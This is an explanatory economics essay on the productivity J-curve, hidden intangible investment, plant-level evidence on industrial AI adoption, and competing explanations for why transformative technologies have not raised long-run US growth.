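Measured productivity growth was slow for two decades before the computer boom and slow again after it. This may be partly because of how statisticians count output. According to the theory of the productivity J-curve, official figures understate productivity growth while firms prepare to use a new general-purpose technology, and overstate it once the preparation produces results. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson modeled this idea in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2018, final journal version 2021) and estimated the size of the error for the United States. The name comes from international trade. When a country's currency falls, its trade balance often gets worse before it gets better, which looks like a J on a chart.

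### Two errors, one after the other

If a company pays a crew to put up an office building, statisticians count the building as investment, which is part of output. If it pays employees the same amount to reorganize its work around a new computer system, statisticians usually record a cost and no output, as Syverson explains in his essay for the Economic Innovation Group. But the reorganized company can produce more for years, so the reorganization is also an asset, a kind of intangible capital (lasting productive assets with no physical form).

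Firms that build intangible capital use paid hours and machine time without adding to recorded output, so their productivity looks lower than it is. Later the new capital helps them make things that statisticians do record. Growth accounting credits this extra output to TFP because the hidden capital is missing from the inputs, and productivity growth then looks too high. Brynjolfsson and colleagues combine the two errors in one formula, which in slightly simplified notation is:

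measured TFP growth − true TFP growth = −η × (s_K × g_K + s_L × g_L) + R × s_U × g_U + g_R

Total output here means recorded output plus hidden investment. The share of total output that goes into hidden investment is η (eta), and the share that statisticians record is R = 1 − η. K is ordinary capital, L is labor and U is hidden intangible capital. Each s is an input's income as a fraction of recorded output, and each g is a growth rate.

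The first term is negative because some of the growth in ordinary capital and labor goes into things nobody records. The second is positive because growth in hidden capital adds to recorded output. The last is negative in years when firms raise the share of output they divert and positive when they lower it.

For example, suppose an economy produces 100 units a year with a fixed amount of labor and ordinary capital, and its true TFP never changes. In years 1 to 4, firms divert 3 units of output a year to training and redesign that nobody records. Each diverted unit becomes a unit of hidden capital, which adds 0.15 units a year to output from the next year on and never wears out.

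| Year | Hidden capital at start | Total output | Diverted | Recorded output | Measured TFP growth (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 | – |
| 1 | 0 | 100 | 3 | 97 | −3.0 |
| 2 | 3 | 100.45 | 3 | 97.45 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 6 | 100.9 | 3 | 97.9 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 9 | 101.35 | 3 | 98.35 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 12 | 101.8 | 0 | 101.8 | 3.5 |
| 6 | 12 | 101.8 | 0 | 101.8 | 0 |

True TFP growth is zero throughout, so everything in the last column is error. In year 1 people produce as much as before, but recorded output falls by 3 percent, which is the last term of the formula. In years 2 to 4 the diverted share is steady and the second term adds about half a point a year, so measured growth is already too high, although recorded output is still too low. In year 5 the staff return to ordinary work and recorded output jumps. The first term is zero because labor and ordinary capital do not grow. Even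 if they had added 2 percent a year to output, the term would have been only −0.06 points.

Output ends up permanently 1.8 percent higher, which is a level effect. If firms continued to divert 3 units every year, as they might with a technology that keeps improving, there would be no jump in year 5, and recorded output would not pass its old level until year 8.

Diverting a constant share of output to unmeasured investment lowers measured growth only once, when the diversion begins. Measured growth stays lower year after year only if firms divert a larger share every year.

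### Looking for hidden capital in share prices

Brynjolfsson and colleagues used stock market values to estimate unrecorded investment. Investors pay for a company's trained staff and working methods as well as its buildings. If companies with an extra $1 of some recorded asset are typically worth $2 more, about $1 of hidden capital seems to come with that asset.

Using about 268,000 yearly observations of US listed companies from 1962 to 2017, they compared companies' market value with their total assets and accumulated spending on research and development (R&D). An extra dollar of total assets was associated with almost exactly a dollar of market value. An extra dollar of R&D was associated with $2.73, or $2.16 after allowing for lasting differences between companies. This suggests that each dollar of R&D brings roughly another dollar of hidden capital.

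Brynjolfsson and colleagues had no such data on companies' computers and software, so they relied on a 2002 study by Brynjolfsson, Lorin Hitt and Shinkyu Yang. In that study, each dollar of computer capital was associated with about $12 of market value, with a standard error of $4. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used a ratio of 10 for every year, which means $9 of hidden capital for every recorded dollar.

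To convert the ratios into growth rates, they assumed that hidden capital grows as fast as ordinary capital. They also corrected for a habit of growth accounting, which treats all income that does not go to workers as income from ordinary capital. The result is a simpler formula:

true TFP growth = (1 − η) × measured TFP growth + η × (g_I − g_K)

Here g_I is the growth rate of hidden investment. Suppose measured TFP grows by 0.4 percent a year, 3 percent of output goes into hidden investment, and this investment grows by 10 percent a year while ordinary capital grows by 2 percent. True TFP growth is then 0.97 × 0.4 + 0.03 × (10 − 2), or about 0.6 percent. If hidden investment also grew by 2 percent, the correction would be close to zero.

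This is why correcting for the hidden capital that comes with R&D makes little difference. Firms have invested in R&D at a fairly steady rate for decades, and the correction puts TFP only 1.6 percent below the official level at the end of 2017. The same correction for computer hardware puts TFP 3.2 percent above the official level at the end of 2016. Software investment grew much faster than other investment, and correcting for software alone puts TFP 12.4 percent above the official level at the beginning of 2017.

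In the 2021 version, Brynjolfsson and colleagues put the combined correction for hardware and software at 11.3 percent at the end of 2004 and 15.9 percent at the end of 2017. The table gives the effect on annual TFP growth.

| Period | Official TFP growth (%) | Corrected TFP growth (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1995–2004 | 1.63 | 2.20 |
| 2005–2017 | 0.40 | 0.71 |
| Slowdown (points) | 1.23 | 1.49 |

The correction raises growth in both periods, but by more in the first, so the slowdown after 2004 becomes larger. In *The Productivity J-Curve*, a talk on the same work, Syverson (2022) said that the theory does not explain the slowdown.

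The estimates show firms building hidden capital fastest during the boom of the late 1990s. By the end of the decade, hidden investment tied to software was making measured TFP growth too low by up to 1.25 percentage points a year. The estimates therefore don't support a popular version of the story, in which firms built up hidden capital in the 1980s and benefited from it in the boom.

The correction also fails to resolve the Solow paradox. About 6 points of the 11.3 percent gap between corrected and official TFP built up from 1995 to 2004, which leaves only about 5 points from before 1995. Even if all of those 5 points arose after 1973, they would add about 0.2 points a year to TFP growth, compared with the 1.7-point fall that Triplett estimated.

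### Weak points in the estimate

The size of the correction depends mainly on the borrowed ratio. The $12 estimate has a standard error of $4, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from $4 to $20. The correction is roughly proportional to the amount of hidden capital. With a ratio of 5 instead of 10, the software correction would be between 5 and 6 percent instead of 12.4 percent, and with a ratio of 2 it would be between 1 and 2 percent.

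A high market value can also have other causes. The model assumes perfect competition, but some companies that use a lot of software are valuable because they have few rivals. The method would count their expected monopoly profits as hidden capital. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their regressions descriptive and don't claim that hidden capital causes the high valuations. They also point out that the method misses any hidden capital unrelated to recorded assets, which would make its estimates too low.

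The assumption that hidden capital grows only as fast as ordinary capital may matter just as much. Hidden investment follows software investment in the calculation, and software investment has usually grown much faster than other investment, so over several decades the hidden stock should have grown faster too. In the fuller formula in the paper's appendix, this lowers true TFP growth, because the faster growth of a hidden input accounts for some of what looks like progress. If hidden capital earned 5 percent of recorded output and grew 5 points a year faster than ordinary capital, the missing term would be about a quarter of a point a year, which is most of the 0.31-point correction for 2005 to 2017.

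The evidence for the second half of the J is even weaker. By these estimates, software was still in the first phase in 2017, and R&D was close to a steady state. Only hardware had entered the second phase, when growth is overstated, and its TFP correction had moved only slightly back toward zero.

### AI in American factories

Data on individual plants can show whether adopting a new technology lowers recorded output at first. For *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (2025), McElheran, Yang and colleagues worked with the US Census Bureau to ask manufacturers about their use of AI. Their main sample covers about 28,500 plants in 2021, before the chatbots of late 2022 appeared. About 23 percent of the plants used AI, and few used it intensively. They used it for tasks such as inspecting products, scheduling production and predicting when machines would need maintenance.

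McElheran and colleagues combined the answers into an index of AI use. Plants with a higher index produced more, but the difference disappeared when the researchers compared plants of similar size in the same industry. After they also controlled for capital, management practices and other digital technology, a plant one standard deviation higher on the index had 1.33 percent lower total factor productivity (TFP).

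This figure may understate the loss, because well-run plants are probably more likely to adopt new technology. To get around this problem, they looked for something that affects AI use but has no other link to productivity, and chose whether the plant's manager named a lack of AI expertise as an obstacle. AI use was 0.08 standard deviations higher at plants whose managers did not name it. Using only this difference, they estimated that a one-standard-deviation rise in AI use lowers TFP by about 44 percent. The estimate applies to the roughly 3 percent of plants where expertise determined whether they adopted AI.

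This estimate deserves little weight. Plants whose managers did not cite a lack of expertise had about 6 percent lower value added, other things equal. The method attributes the whole gap to AI and multiplies it by about twelve because the two groups of plants differed so little in AI use. If the managers' answers are related to productivity for any other reason, the method multiplies that error by about twelve as well.

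McElheran and colleagues ran a sensible check. In workshops that make small custom batches, and in firms with a single plant, the answer predicted neither AI use nor productivity. Still, the method implies that one standard deviation more AI would eliminate all of the average plant's earnings, which were about $11 million a year in the sample.

The third test is more believable. It covers about 55,000 manufacturing firms from 2012 to 2017 and assumes that practically none used AI in 2012. Firms one standard deviation higher on AI use lost about 2 percent of value added, given their labor and capital. The heavier users then grew faster. One standard deviation more AI use in 2017 was associated with 0.8 percent more employment growth and 0.3 percent more growth in sales per worker from 2017 to 2021.

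Within the period the data cover, firms recovered less than a fifth of the loss, though the two productivity measures differ slightly. This estimate includes only firms that survived until 2021. The losses are unlikely to come from struggling plants that turned to AI in desperation, since prior productivity did not predict AI use in the companion paper, *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026). Results also differed widely between firms. Young firms did better than old ones, and firms that pursued new markets lost less than others.

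### Delayed gains and mismeasured gains

McElheran and colleagues think these losses are real and not a statistical error. Using the same method that gave the 44 percent figure, they find that plants that used more AI had more half-finished goods, bought more robots and employed fewer people. Plants more than 25 years old had the largest losses. Many had dropped management practices that used to work, such as having ordinary workers review performance figures, and the researchers estimate that this explains about half of the TFP loss at older plants.

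In the model of Brynjolfsson and colleagues, true productivity does not fall. The economy produces as much as before, but statisticians miss some of the output. By contrast, if a factory's staff forget how to run its old production line, the factory loses intangible capital and its productivity really falls. The line between the two cases is blurred, though. Output lost during a disruption is an investment if the firm learns something lasting from it, and is simply lost otherwise. Brynjolfsson and colleagues include adjustment costs of the first kind in hidden capital.

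Productivity gains can also come late without any unmeasured investment. Factory owners put off redesigning their plants for electricity because the old ones still worked, and while they waited, the official figures accurately showed little gain.

All these accounts predict slow growth followed by faster growth, so we can't distinguish them using the national figures. If the gains were merely late, the later boom is a real speedup in TFP, but if firms had been building hidden capital, part of the boom is the return on that earlier investment, and the true speedup is smaller than it looks. A forecaster who uses the J-curve to explain disappointing figures now should also expect to adjust down the good figures later.

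### Why Britain missed the boom

TFP growth in the United States rose from 0.9 percent a year in the first half of the 1990s to 2.1 percent in the second half. In Britain it fell from 2.6 to 1.3 percent, although British firms were also buying computers. In *The Case of the Missing Productivity Growth*, Basu, Fernald and colleagues (2003) tried to explain the difference with hidden investment, years before the theory was called the productivity J-curve. If Britain was five or ten years behind in adopting computers, its firms would still have been paying for reorganization while American firms were already benefiting from theirs.

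They tested this idea by comparing industries, and the US results supported it. Industries that had added more information technology in the 1980s and early 1990s had a larger rise in TFP growth after 1995. Among industries with similar earlier growth in information technology, those adding it faster in the late 1990s had lower TFP growth, as one would expect if they were diverting effort to reorganization.

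In Britain, earlier purchases of the technology had no visible relation to later TFP growth. But TFP grew more slowly where investment in the technology was rising fastest, which Basu and colleagues took as a sign of hidden investment. In the published version, however, Basu, Fernald and colleagues (2004) concluded that the technology's net effect on British TFP growth was positive, so it could not explain the slowdown. They also tentatively forecast faster British TFP growth over the next decade. That forecast is hard to judge because of the 2008 financial crisis and the long stagnation of British productivity that followed.

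In a comment published with the paper by Basu and colleagues, the economist Olivier Blanchard doubted that Britain had lagged. In one set of estimates, the technology's contribution to British growth rose from 0.27 percentage points a year in the early 1990s to 0.48 in the late 1990s, while its contribution to American growth rose from 0.43 to 0.87. If a rise in investment depresses measured TFP, American TFP should have been depressed more.

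Blanchard also saw no dip in American general-merchandise stores, where the theory gives most reason to expect one. While the stores were reorganizing around computers, growth in sales per hour rose from 3.4 to 6.7 percent a year, and profits rose too. Factories that changed owners showed no dip either. In a 1987 study, their TFP climbed steadily from 3.9 percent below that of comparable plants to 1.2 percent below over seven years. Blanchard admitted that reorganizing after a takeover may differ from reorganizing around a new technology.

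The other commentator, Giovanni Violante, pointed to more ordinary causes. Britain was getting less growth from catching up with the United States, and between 1993 and 1996 its government restricted large stores outside town centers. Violante estimated that these restrictions could explain over 60 percent of the difference between the two countries.

Violante nevertheless thought that hidden capital was part of the explanation. He calculated how much of it would make true TFP growth change by the same amount in both countries. The amount was 26 percent of a year's output outside the technology industries when he used a measure of hidden capital from the US stock market, and about 50 percent when he used one based on purchases of the technology. He considered both amounts plausible, but they cannot be evidence that the capital exists because he chose them to close the gap.

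The two measures also give different results for the late 1990s. True TFP growth slowed by 0.1 points on the stock market measure and sped up by 0.7 points on the other. Violante warned that the stock market measure would mislead if share prices in the 1990s were too high. When the paper was presented at a conference, Susanto Basu cited studies from before the stock market bubble in which a dollar of information technology was associated with $5 of market value, half the ratio that Brynjolfsson and colleagues later used.

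### Could it excuse any slow patch?

Syverson writes in his essay for the Economic Innovation Group that official figures can understate productivity growth for well over a decade, so even persistently slow measured growth would not show that AI has no effect. The reasoning is valid, but an enthusiast could use it to dismiss any disappointing figure.

A calculation for AI by Brynjolfsson and colleagues illustrates the danger. US output grew by 2.72 percent a year from 2000 to 2007 and 2.17 percent a year from 2010 to 2017. The 0.55-point drop was worth $107 billion in the 2017 economy. Companies had recorded between $26 billion and $39 billion of investment in AI in 2016, so hidden investment of 2.7 to 4.1 times that amount would fill the gap. The researchers called this "not implausible", given the much higher ratio for computers.

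However, $107 billion of new hidden investment accounts for only one year of slow growth. By Brynjolfsson and colleagues' formula, hidden investment would have had to rise by 0.55 percent of output every year to keep growth down by 0.55 points a year for seven years. By 2017 it would have reached almost 4 percent of output, or about $750 billion, 19 to 29 times the recorded investment in AI. The researchers agreed that AI was unlikely to explain much of the shortfall in the earlier years.

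The same arithmetic limits how much slow growth the J-curve can explain. To hide a full percentage point of growth every year for a decade, firms would have to be putting nearly 10 percent of all output into unrecorded training and redesign by the end of the decade. An effort that large should show up in surveys of how employees spend their time or of what firms pay trainers and consultants. If those surveys showed that such work had stayed at a steady share of output, the J-curve could not be the reason for slow growth.

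Firms also have to expect a return. Daron Acemoglu asked Basu and colleagues whether buying computers would have made sense with lags as long as their explanation required, when firms could have earned interest on the money instead. At 7 percent interest, a dollar that earns nothing for ten years must be worth about two dollars by the end to match. So the longer the dip is supposed to last, the larger the later gains must be to justify the investment.

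The J-curve theory would fail if firms stopped increasing their hidden investment and measured productivity growth still did not rise over the following decade. It would also fail if the firms and industries that reorganized early gained no more than the rest, as seems to have happened in Britain in the 1990s. If the share prices of heavy adopters fell to the value of their recorded assets, with no gain in output, that would suggest the hidden capital had never existed. If AI has already reached the later phase of the curve, there should be evidence that firms have stopped diverting a growing share of their output to preparing for it.

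## Why have transformative technologies not changed the long-run growth rate?

Delays and unrecorded investment explain why the gains from a new technology come late, but not why growth in US income per person settled back to about 2 percent a year afterward. Economists have several explanations. Each technology may have been too small a part of the economy to raise overall growth much, or the tasks it left unimproved may have held back everything else. Each may have arrived just as the boost from an older one faded. Inventing may have become harder as fast as the number of researchers grew. Or growth may have sped up in ways that GDP leaves out.

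### A small share of spending

Hulten (1978), in *Growth Accounting with Intermediate Inputs*, proved a rule for how much one industry's progress matters to the whole economy:

growth of the economy's TFP = sum over all industries of (industry's sales ÷ GDP) × industry's TFP growth

If an industry has sales worth 4 percent of GDP and learns to make 10 percent more from the same inputs, the economy's TFP rises by 0.4 percent. The industry may then shed workers or hire more, but for a small improvement this hardly changes the overall gain. In competitive markets an additional worker adds about the same value in every industry, so moving a few workers between industries has almost no effect on total output.

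The rule counts sales to other firms, so the shares add up to more than 100 percent. Suppose farms sell $40 of wheat to bakeries, and the bakeries sell $100 of bread to households, which is the economy's whole final output. If farms and bakeries both become 1 percent more efficient, TFP rises by 0.4 + 1.0 = 1.4 percent.

Hulten assumed competitive markets, constant returns to scale, and fixed totals of labor and capital. Holding capital fixed leaves out part of the effect, because firms invest more when technology improves. In an earlier study of the United States from 1948 to 1966, Hulten found that counting this extra capital raised productivity's contribution to growth from 1.42 to 2.67 percentage points a year.

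Famous inventions can therefore add little to growth, as steam did in Britain before 1830. But a small share of income does not explain a small effect on growth if the improvement is large enough. According to Jones, a desktop computer has roughly 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s. If the tasks that computers do had earned a constant 3 percent of income since then, this improvement would have raised output by a factor of 100,000,000^0.03, or about 1.74. Over fifty years, that is 1.1 percentage points of growth a year, more than half of the long-run trend.

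Hulten's rule is exact only for small changes, because income shares don't stay constant when a technology improves a great deal. *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks* (Baqaee and Farhi, 2019) extends the rule to large changes, where the result depends partly on how easily firms and households can substitute one thing for another.

### Weak links

Growth depends on what is essential yet hard to improve, a problem economists call Baumol's cost disease. Michael Kremer's 1993 model, partly inspired by the O-ring failure that destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, treats production as a chain of tasks in which one failure can ruin the product. Jones builds on this idea in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, pointing out that a computer can invert a matrix very quickly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert.

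The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one task can stand in for another. Divide all tasks into those that a technology will improve, with output X, and the rest, with output Z. A standard way to combine them into total output Y is

Y^ρ = a × X^ρ + b × Z^ρ, where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The numbers *a* and *b* reflect each group's importance. When σ is below one, ρ is negative. In competitive markets, the improving tasks' share of income is s = a × X^ρ / Y^ρ, and the share of the rest is 1 − s = b × Z^ρ / Y^ρ.

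Now suppose the improving tasks become free, so that people can have unlimited amounts of X. Because ρ is negative, X^ρ shrinks to zero as X grows. If Z has not changed, the new output satisfies

Y_new^ρ = b × Z^ρ = (1 − s) × Y_old^ρ

and taking the root gives

Y_new / Y_old = (1 − s)^(1/ρ) = (1 − s)^(−σ/(1−σ))

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, derive the same formula. Conversable Economist reports Jones's calculation that GDP would rise by only 19 percent if AI replaced all cognitive labor, taken as 50 percent of the economy's inputs. The formula gives the same result for s = 0.5 and σ = 0.2 (2^0.25 ≈ 1.19). Software is about 2 percent of the economy, so with σ = 0.5, free and unlimited software would raise output by about 2 percent (1/0.98 ≈ 1.02). The table gives the percentage rise in output for other values of s and σ.

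| Share of income earned by the tasks that become free | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | 0.5 | 2 | 6 |
| One-third | 11 | 50 | 238 |
| One-half | 19 | 100 | 700 |

At σ = 1 the gain has no limit, even for software. So the result depends heavily on σ, which nobody has measured directly. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3. They start from estimates of how easily firms substitute capital for labor, which average 0.3 in a review of many studies and fall between 0.5 and 0.7 in one recent paper. Those estimates include firms' ability to hand new tasks to machines, so σ itself should be lower.

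Weak links also explain why a small share of income shrinks as the tasks that earn it improve. If tasks earn 2 percent of income and σ = 0.5, the first doubling of their output raises total output by 1 percent, the second by half a percent, and the third by a quarter of a percent. A thousandfold improvement raises total output by 2 percent, compared with 15 percent if the share had stayed constant.

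### When the freed workers move

The 19 percent also rests on the assumption that the remaining tasks get no extra workers. If half of all work became free, the people who used to do it would look for other jobs. Suppose for simplicity that people do all the work and earn the same wage, so that tasks earning a share s of income employ a share s of workers. Once everyone has moved, the remaining tasks have 1/(1 − s) times as many workers as before, and Z rises by the same factor. Output then rises by

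(1 − s)^(−σ/(1−σ)) × 1/(1 − s) = (1 − s)^(−1/(1−σ))

For s = 0.5 and σ = 0.2, this is 2^1.25, or 2.38. Output more than doubles, compared with a 19 percent rise when nobody moved. For s = 0.02 and σ = 0.5, the gain doubles from 2 to 4 percent.

The larger figures are too optimistic for the first years, because an accountant can't become an electrician overnight and may never be as good at it. Part of the income from the automated tasks would also have gone to machines, which may be useless for other work. Over a century, though, workers move. About half of American workers farmed in 1870, and fewer than 2 in 100 do now. The version in which workers move is therefore the better guide to 150 years of growth, and in it automation can raise output a great deal.

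Workers can also shift between tasks within a single job. Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, argue that when a machine takes over one task, the worker can focus on the others. Those tasks become more valuable, so pay can rise even though machines do more of the work.

Weak links also offer another explanation for steady growth. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Jones (2025) describes a model in which machines take over a constant fraction θ of the remaining human tasks every year. The same number of workers concentrates on fewer and fewer tasks, and output per worker eventually grows at the rate θ/(1 − σ). If σ is 0.3 and machines take over 1.4 percent of the remaining tasks each year, growth is 1.4/0.7 = 2 percent. Looms, electric motors and computers could each have automated some tasks without changing that rate, as long as none of them raised θ.

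Jones contrasts this with Joseph Zeira's 1998 model, in which σ equals one and automation raises the share of income that goes to capital. Growth in that model equals the rate of other technical progress divided by one minus the capital share, so a rise in the share from one-third to one-half would raise growth from 2 to about 2.7 percent. The model fits the evidence badly, because Americans automated a great deal in the twentieth century while growth and the capital share stayed fairly stable.

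The weak-links model gives exactly steady growth only when machines do nearly everything, and Jones admits that it may not apply to a modern economy yet. It also assumes that the fraction θ is constant, which is much of what needs explaining.

### The shrinking income share of computers

The best evidence for weak links is that firms have far more computing power than in 2000 but spend a smaller share of their income on it, as one would expect if σ is below one. If computers could easily replace other inputs, that share would have grown as computers became cheaper. Jones and Tonetti found that information technology's share of private business income rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0 percent. In a talk published as the San Francisco Fed's *AI and Economic Growth* (2025), Jones gave lower figures, measured as a share of GDP, that also rose and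 then fell.

Computers' share of income rose in the 1990s, even though computer prices fell fastest in those years. With a fixed set of tasks, the share should have fallen fastest then too. It rose because firms were giving computers new tasks, such as tracking stock in warehouses. The share therefore depends on how cheap computing becomes and how many new uses firms find for it. Part of the fall since 2000 may be due to new uses coming more slowly.

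Growth accounting also suggests that computers contributed mostly by taking on new tasks, which the weak-links formula leaves out. Byrne, Oliner and Sichel estimate that firms' growing stock of information technology added 18 or 19 percentage points to cumulative growth in output per hour between 1974 and 2012. Under the weak-links formula, even with computing's peak income share of 4.3 percent and σ = 0.5, free computing would raise output by only 4.5 percent, or about 9 percent if freed workers moved to other work.

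*Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026) objects to Jones's fixed set of tasks for a similar reason. Jones and Tonetti defend the fixed set by treating inventions as new ways to do old tasks. Farmers, for example, have always had to till the soil, first by hand, then with an ox and a plow, and now with a satellite-guided tractor. This approach works well for farming but less well for tasks that nobody did before, such as repairing computers. Jones and Tonetti also tried a version with new products, which they say gave many of the same predictions.

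### One wave after another

Each technology may have raised the level of income without permanently raising its growth rate, and the next technology may have arrived as that effect faded. The table shows how three such waves can produce a straight trend line. In this example, other sources of growth supply a steady 1 percent a year. Each wave's contribution rises to 1 percentage point over 40 years and fades over the next 40, and a new wave starts every 40 years. All figures are growth in percent a year.

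| Year | Other sources | Wave 1 | Wave 2 | Wave 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0 | – | – | 1.0 |
| 20 | 1.0 | 0.5 | – | – | 1.5 |
| 40 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | – | 2.0 |
| 60 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | – | 2.0 |
| 80 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 1.0 | – | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| 120 | 1.0 | – | 0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 140 | 1.0 | – | – | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 160 | 1.0 | – | – | 0 | 1.0 |

Each wave eventually raises income by about 49 percent. An economist in year 120 who looked back over the previous 80 years would see constant growth of 2 percent, and might conclude that the second and third waves had no effect on growth. Without the third wave, growth would have fallen to 1 percent by then, and income would have been 18 percent lower.

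Jones argued in his San Francisco talk that with only the steam engine, or only electricity, the economy would soon have run into diminishing returns, and that it needed the next big idea to stay on its 2 percent growth trend. He calls this the pessimistic view, because by the same logic AI might only keep the old trend going.

The decades of slow growth are evidence that successive waves of technology sustain the trend. Growth in output per hour halved after 1973, once the wave of electricity and the combustion engine had faded, and slowed again when the computer boom ended. The waves seem to have left gaps in the real economy, unlike in the table, where they overlap perfectly.

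Economists have traced gains of about 23 percent to steam and railways and 6 percent to electric motors. Both are well short of 49 percent, although these figures leave out some of each technology's effects. If three or four great inventions supplied half of all growth, most of their effect must have come through spillovers that economists have not traced.

There is no obvious reason why great inventions should arrive at regular intervals. Steady growth is easier to explain if many waves of invention of different sizes overlap, including chemicals, refrigeration, container shipping and better seeds. When dozens of inventions are spreading at once, the start or end of any one of them changes total growth very little. But in that case general-purpose technologies are less special than their reputation suggests, much as Alexander Field suspected.

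### More researchers, smaller yield

Most growth theory starts from Paul Romer's point that any number of people can use the same idea. To make a million workers more productive with computers, a country needs a million computers, but it needs to invent a better way of working only once. Income per person therefore depends on the total number of ideas. Early models based on this implied that more researchers meant permanently faster growth.

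In *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (1995), Jones showed that more researchers do not necessarily bring faster growth. The number of American scientists and engineers doing research and development rose about fivefold between 1950 and the late 1980s, but growth did not rise. In *Sources of U.S. Economic Growth in a World of Ideas* (2002), he estimated that about 80 percent of US growth between 1950 and 1993 came from rising education and a rising share of people doing research, neither of which can rise forever. On this account, growth was steady because Americans and others kept putting more effort into education and research.

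Nicholas Bloom, Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb measured the falling yield directly in their 2020 paper *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* They divided spending on research and development by the wages of skilled workers to get the effective number of researchers. For the whole US economy, this number had risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while TFP growth per researcher had fallen by a factor of 41. In the best-known case, computer chips, doubling the number of transistors at the usual pace had come to take more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

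Jones and Tonetti use the paper's results to choose the numbers in their own model, where

growth rate of ideas = k × R / Q^3

Here R is research effort, Q is the stock of ideas and *k* is a constant. When Q doubles, each researcher adds one-eighth as much to the growth rate. To keep Q growing by 1 percent a year, R has to grow by 3 percent a year, doubling about every 23 years.

In this equation, a technology that helps researchers also has only a level effect. Suppose a new tool permanently doubles *k* while research effort keeps growing by 3 percent a year. Growth in the stock of ideas jumps from 1 to 2 percent a year. But because ideas then accumulate faster, new ones become harder to find more quickly, and growth falls to about 1.3 percent after 23 years and 1.1 percent after 50, on its way back to 1 percent. In the long run, the stock of ideas is about 26 percent larger than it would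 have been (the cube root of 2 is about 1.26).

Bloom and his coauthors found falling research productivity in individual cases, including chips, crops and medical research, which suggests that the decline is not just a result of firms spreading research over more products. Philippon argues that TFP grows by constant amounts. If so, percentage growth rates exaggerate the decline, because the same gain is a smaller percentage of a higher base. But if TFP roughly quadrupled over the period, the absolute gain in TFP per researcher still fell about tenfold.

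The count of researchers is less reliable than it looks, because much early invention happened in workshops that nobody classed as research. Some modern research also goes into copying rivals or working around their patents. Both would exaggerate the fall in research yield. But the measured fall is 41-fold, so the yield could still have fallen a lot even if these errors are large. The chip figures begin only in the 1970s, so uncounted workshop invention should affect them less.

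It is harder to explain why research effort grew at just the right speed to keep growth steady. If ideas become harder to find at one rate and research expands at another, the growth rate should drift. One possible answer is that the drift is slow. In the equation above, if the growth of R rises from 3 to 4 percent a year, the growth of ideas eventually rises from 1 to 1.33 percent, but this takes decades.

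### What GDP leaves out

Nathan Rothschild, one of the richest men in the world, died in 1836 of an infection that a cheap course of antibiotics would probably cure today. GDP includes what people pay for antibiotics but misses most of the benefit of having them.

Statisticians can follow a new product's price only from the time they begin to track it, so GDP leaves out what buyers gain from its introduction. Suppose a product goes on sale for $100, a million people buy it, and demand would have fallen steadily to zero at a price of $500. Buyers spend $100 million, but most of them would have paid more than $100. On average they would have paid $200 more, so their total gain is $200 million.

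In 1996 William Nordhaus measured how far a conventional price index misses improvements in lighting. He compared the cost of a given amount of light, from oil lamps to modern bulbs, with an index built from the prices of lamps and fuel. The index overstated the price of light by roughly a thousandfold over two centuries, or about 3.6 percent a year. In the same year, a commission led by the economist Michael Boskin concluded that the US consumer price index overstated inflation by 1.1 percentage points a year, and attributed about 0.6 points of that to new products and better quality.

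These studies show that true growth was probably faster than 2 percent, but not that growth sped up. Measurement error could have hidden a rise in true growth from 2 to 3 percent only if the yearly error had grown by a full percentage point. Nordhaus found large errors already in the nineteenth century, so there is little sign that the error grew that much.

Adding the value of longer lives to income would probably make growth appear to have slowed, because it would raise growth more in the first half of the twentieth century than in the second. American life expectancy at birth rose from about 47 years in 1900 to 68 in 1950, as clean water, sanitation and the first antibiotics spread, and then to 77 in 2000.

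If GDP undercounts benefits more than it used to, free digital services are the most likely reason. In online surveys published in 2019, Erik Brynjolfsson, Avinash Collis and Felix Eggers asked people how much money they would need to give up various services for a year. The median answer for search engines was $17,530. That is a large share of a typical income, and for most people the choice was hypothetical. People would probably name an even larger sum for giving up electric light or running water, which GDP also undercounts. Syverson used smaller estimates of the benefits of digital services and found that they fell far short of explaining the slowdown after 2004.

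### Which explanations conflict

Several of these explanations fit together: weak links could explain why each wave of technology runs out, and falling research productivity could explain why the economy needs new waves. The explanations differ most on what growth would have been without the great inventions. If each invention was only a small share of spending, growth would have been almost the same without any one of them, but if the waves kept growth from slowing, it would have been much lower without them.

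The slowdowns after 1973 and 2004 support the view that growth comes in waves, as one technology matures and another takes over. So does Jones and Tonetti's estimate that most growth in total factor productivity since 1950 depended on giving new tasks to machines, though ChatGPT supplied their figures on which tasks machines had taken over. A better test would compare industries. If the view is right, productivity growth should fall most in the industries that use a maturing technology most and recover first in those that adopt the next one early.

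Research effort alone cannot explain why growth dropped so abruptly in the 1970s and 1980s and after 2004, because effort kept rising in those periods. Which inventions happened to be available must have mattered too. Over a century or more, however, research effort explains growth better than waves of invention do, because it accounts for why very different technologies produced similar growth.

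Weak links may also explain why research productivity is falling. Engineers can simulate a chip design in software, but they still have to build a factory to find out whether it works. If such steps are the obstacle, research productivity should fall more slowly in fields where computers can do nearly all the work, such as pure mathematics or software, than in medicine, where trials take years. If ideas are running out, it should fall in all these fields. Chip design is a discouraging case, because few fields use computers more heavily and it still needed 18 times as many researchers.

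The GDP explanation conflicts with all the others, because it treats the steady trend as a measurement error. Economists could test it by repeating Nordhaus's exercise for other basic needs, such as travel, warmth, food storage and medical care, from 1870 to the present. So far, the work on lighting and the record on life expectancy suggest that the error was large from the start.

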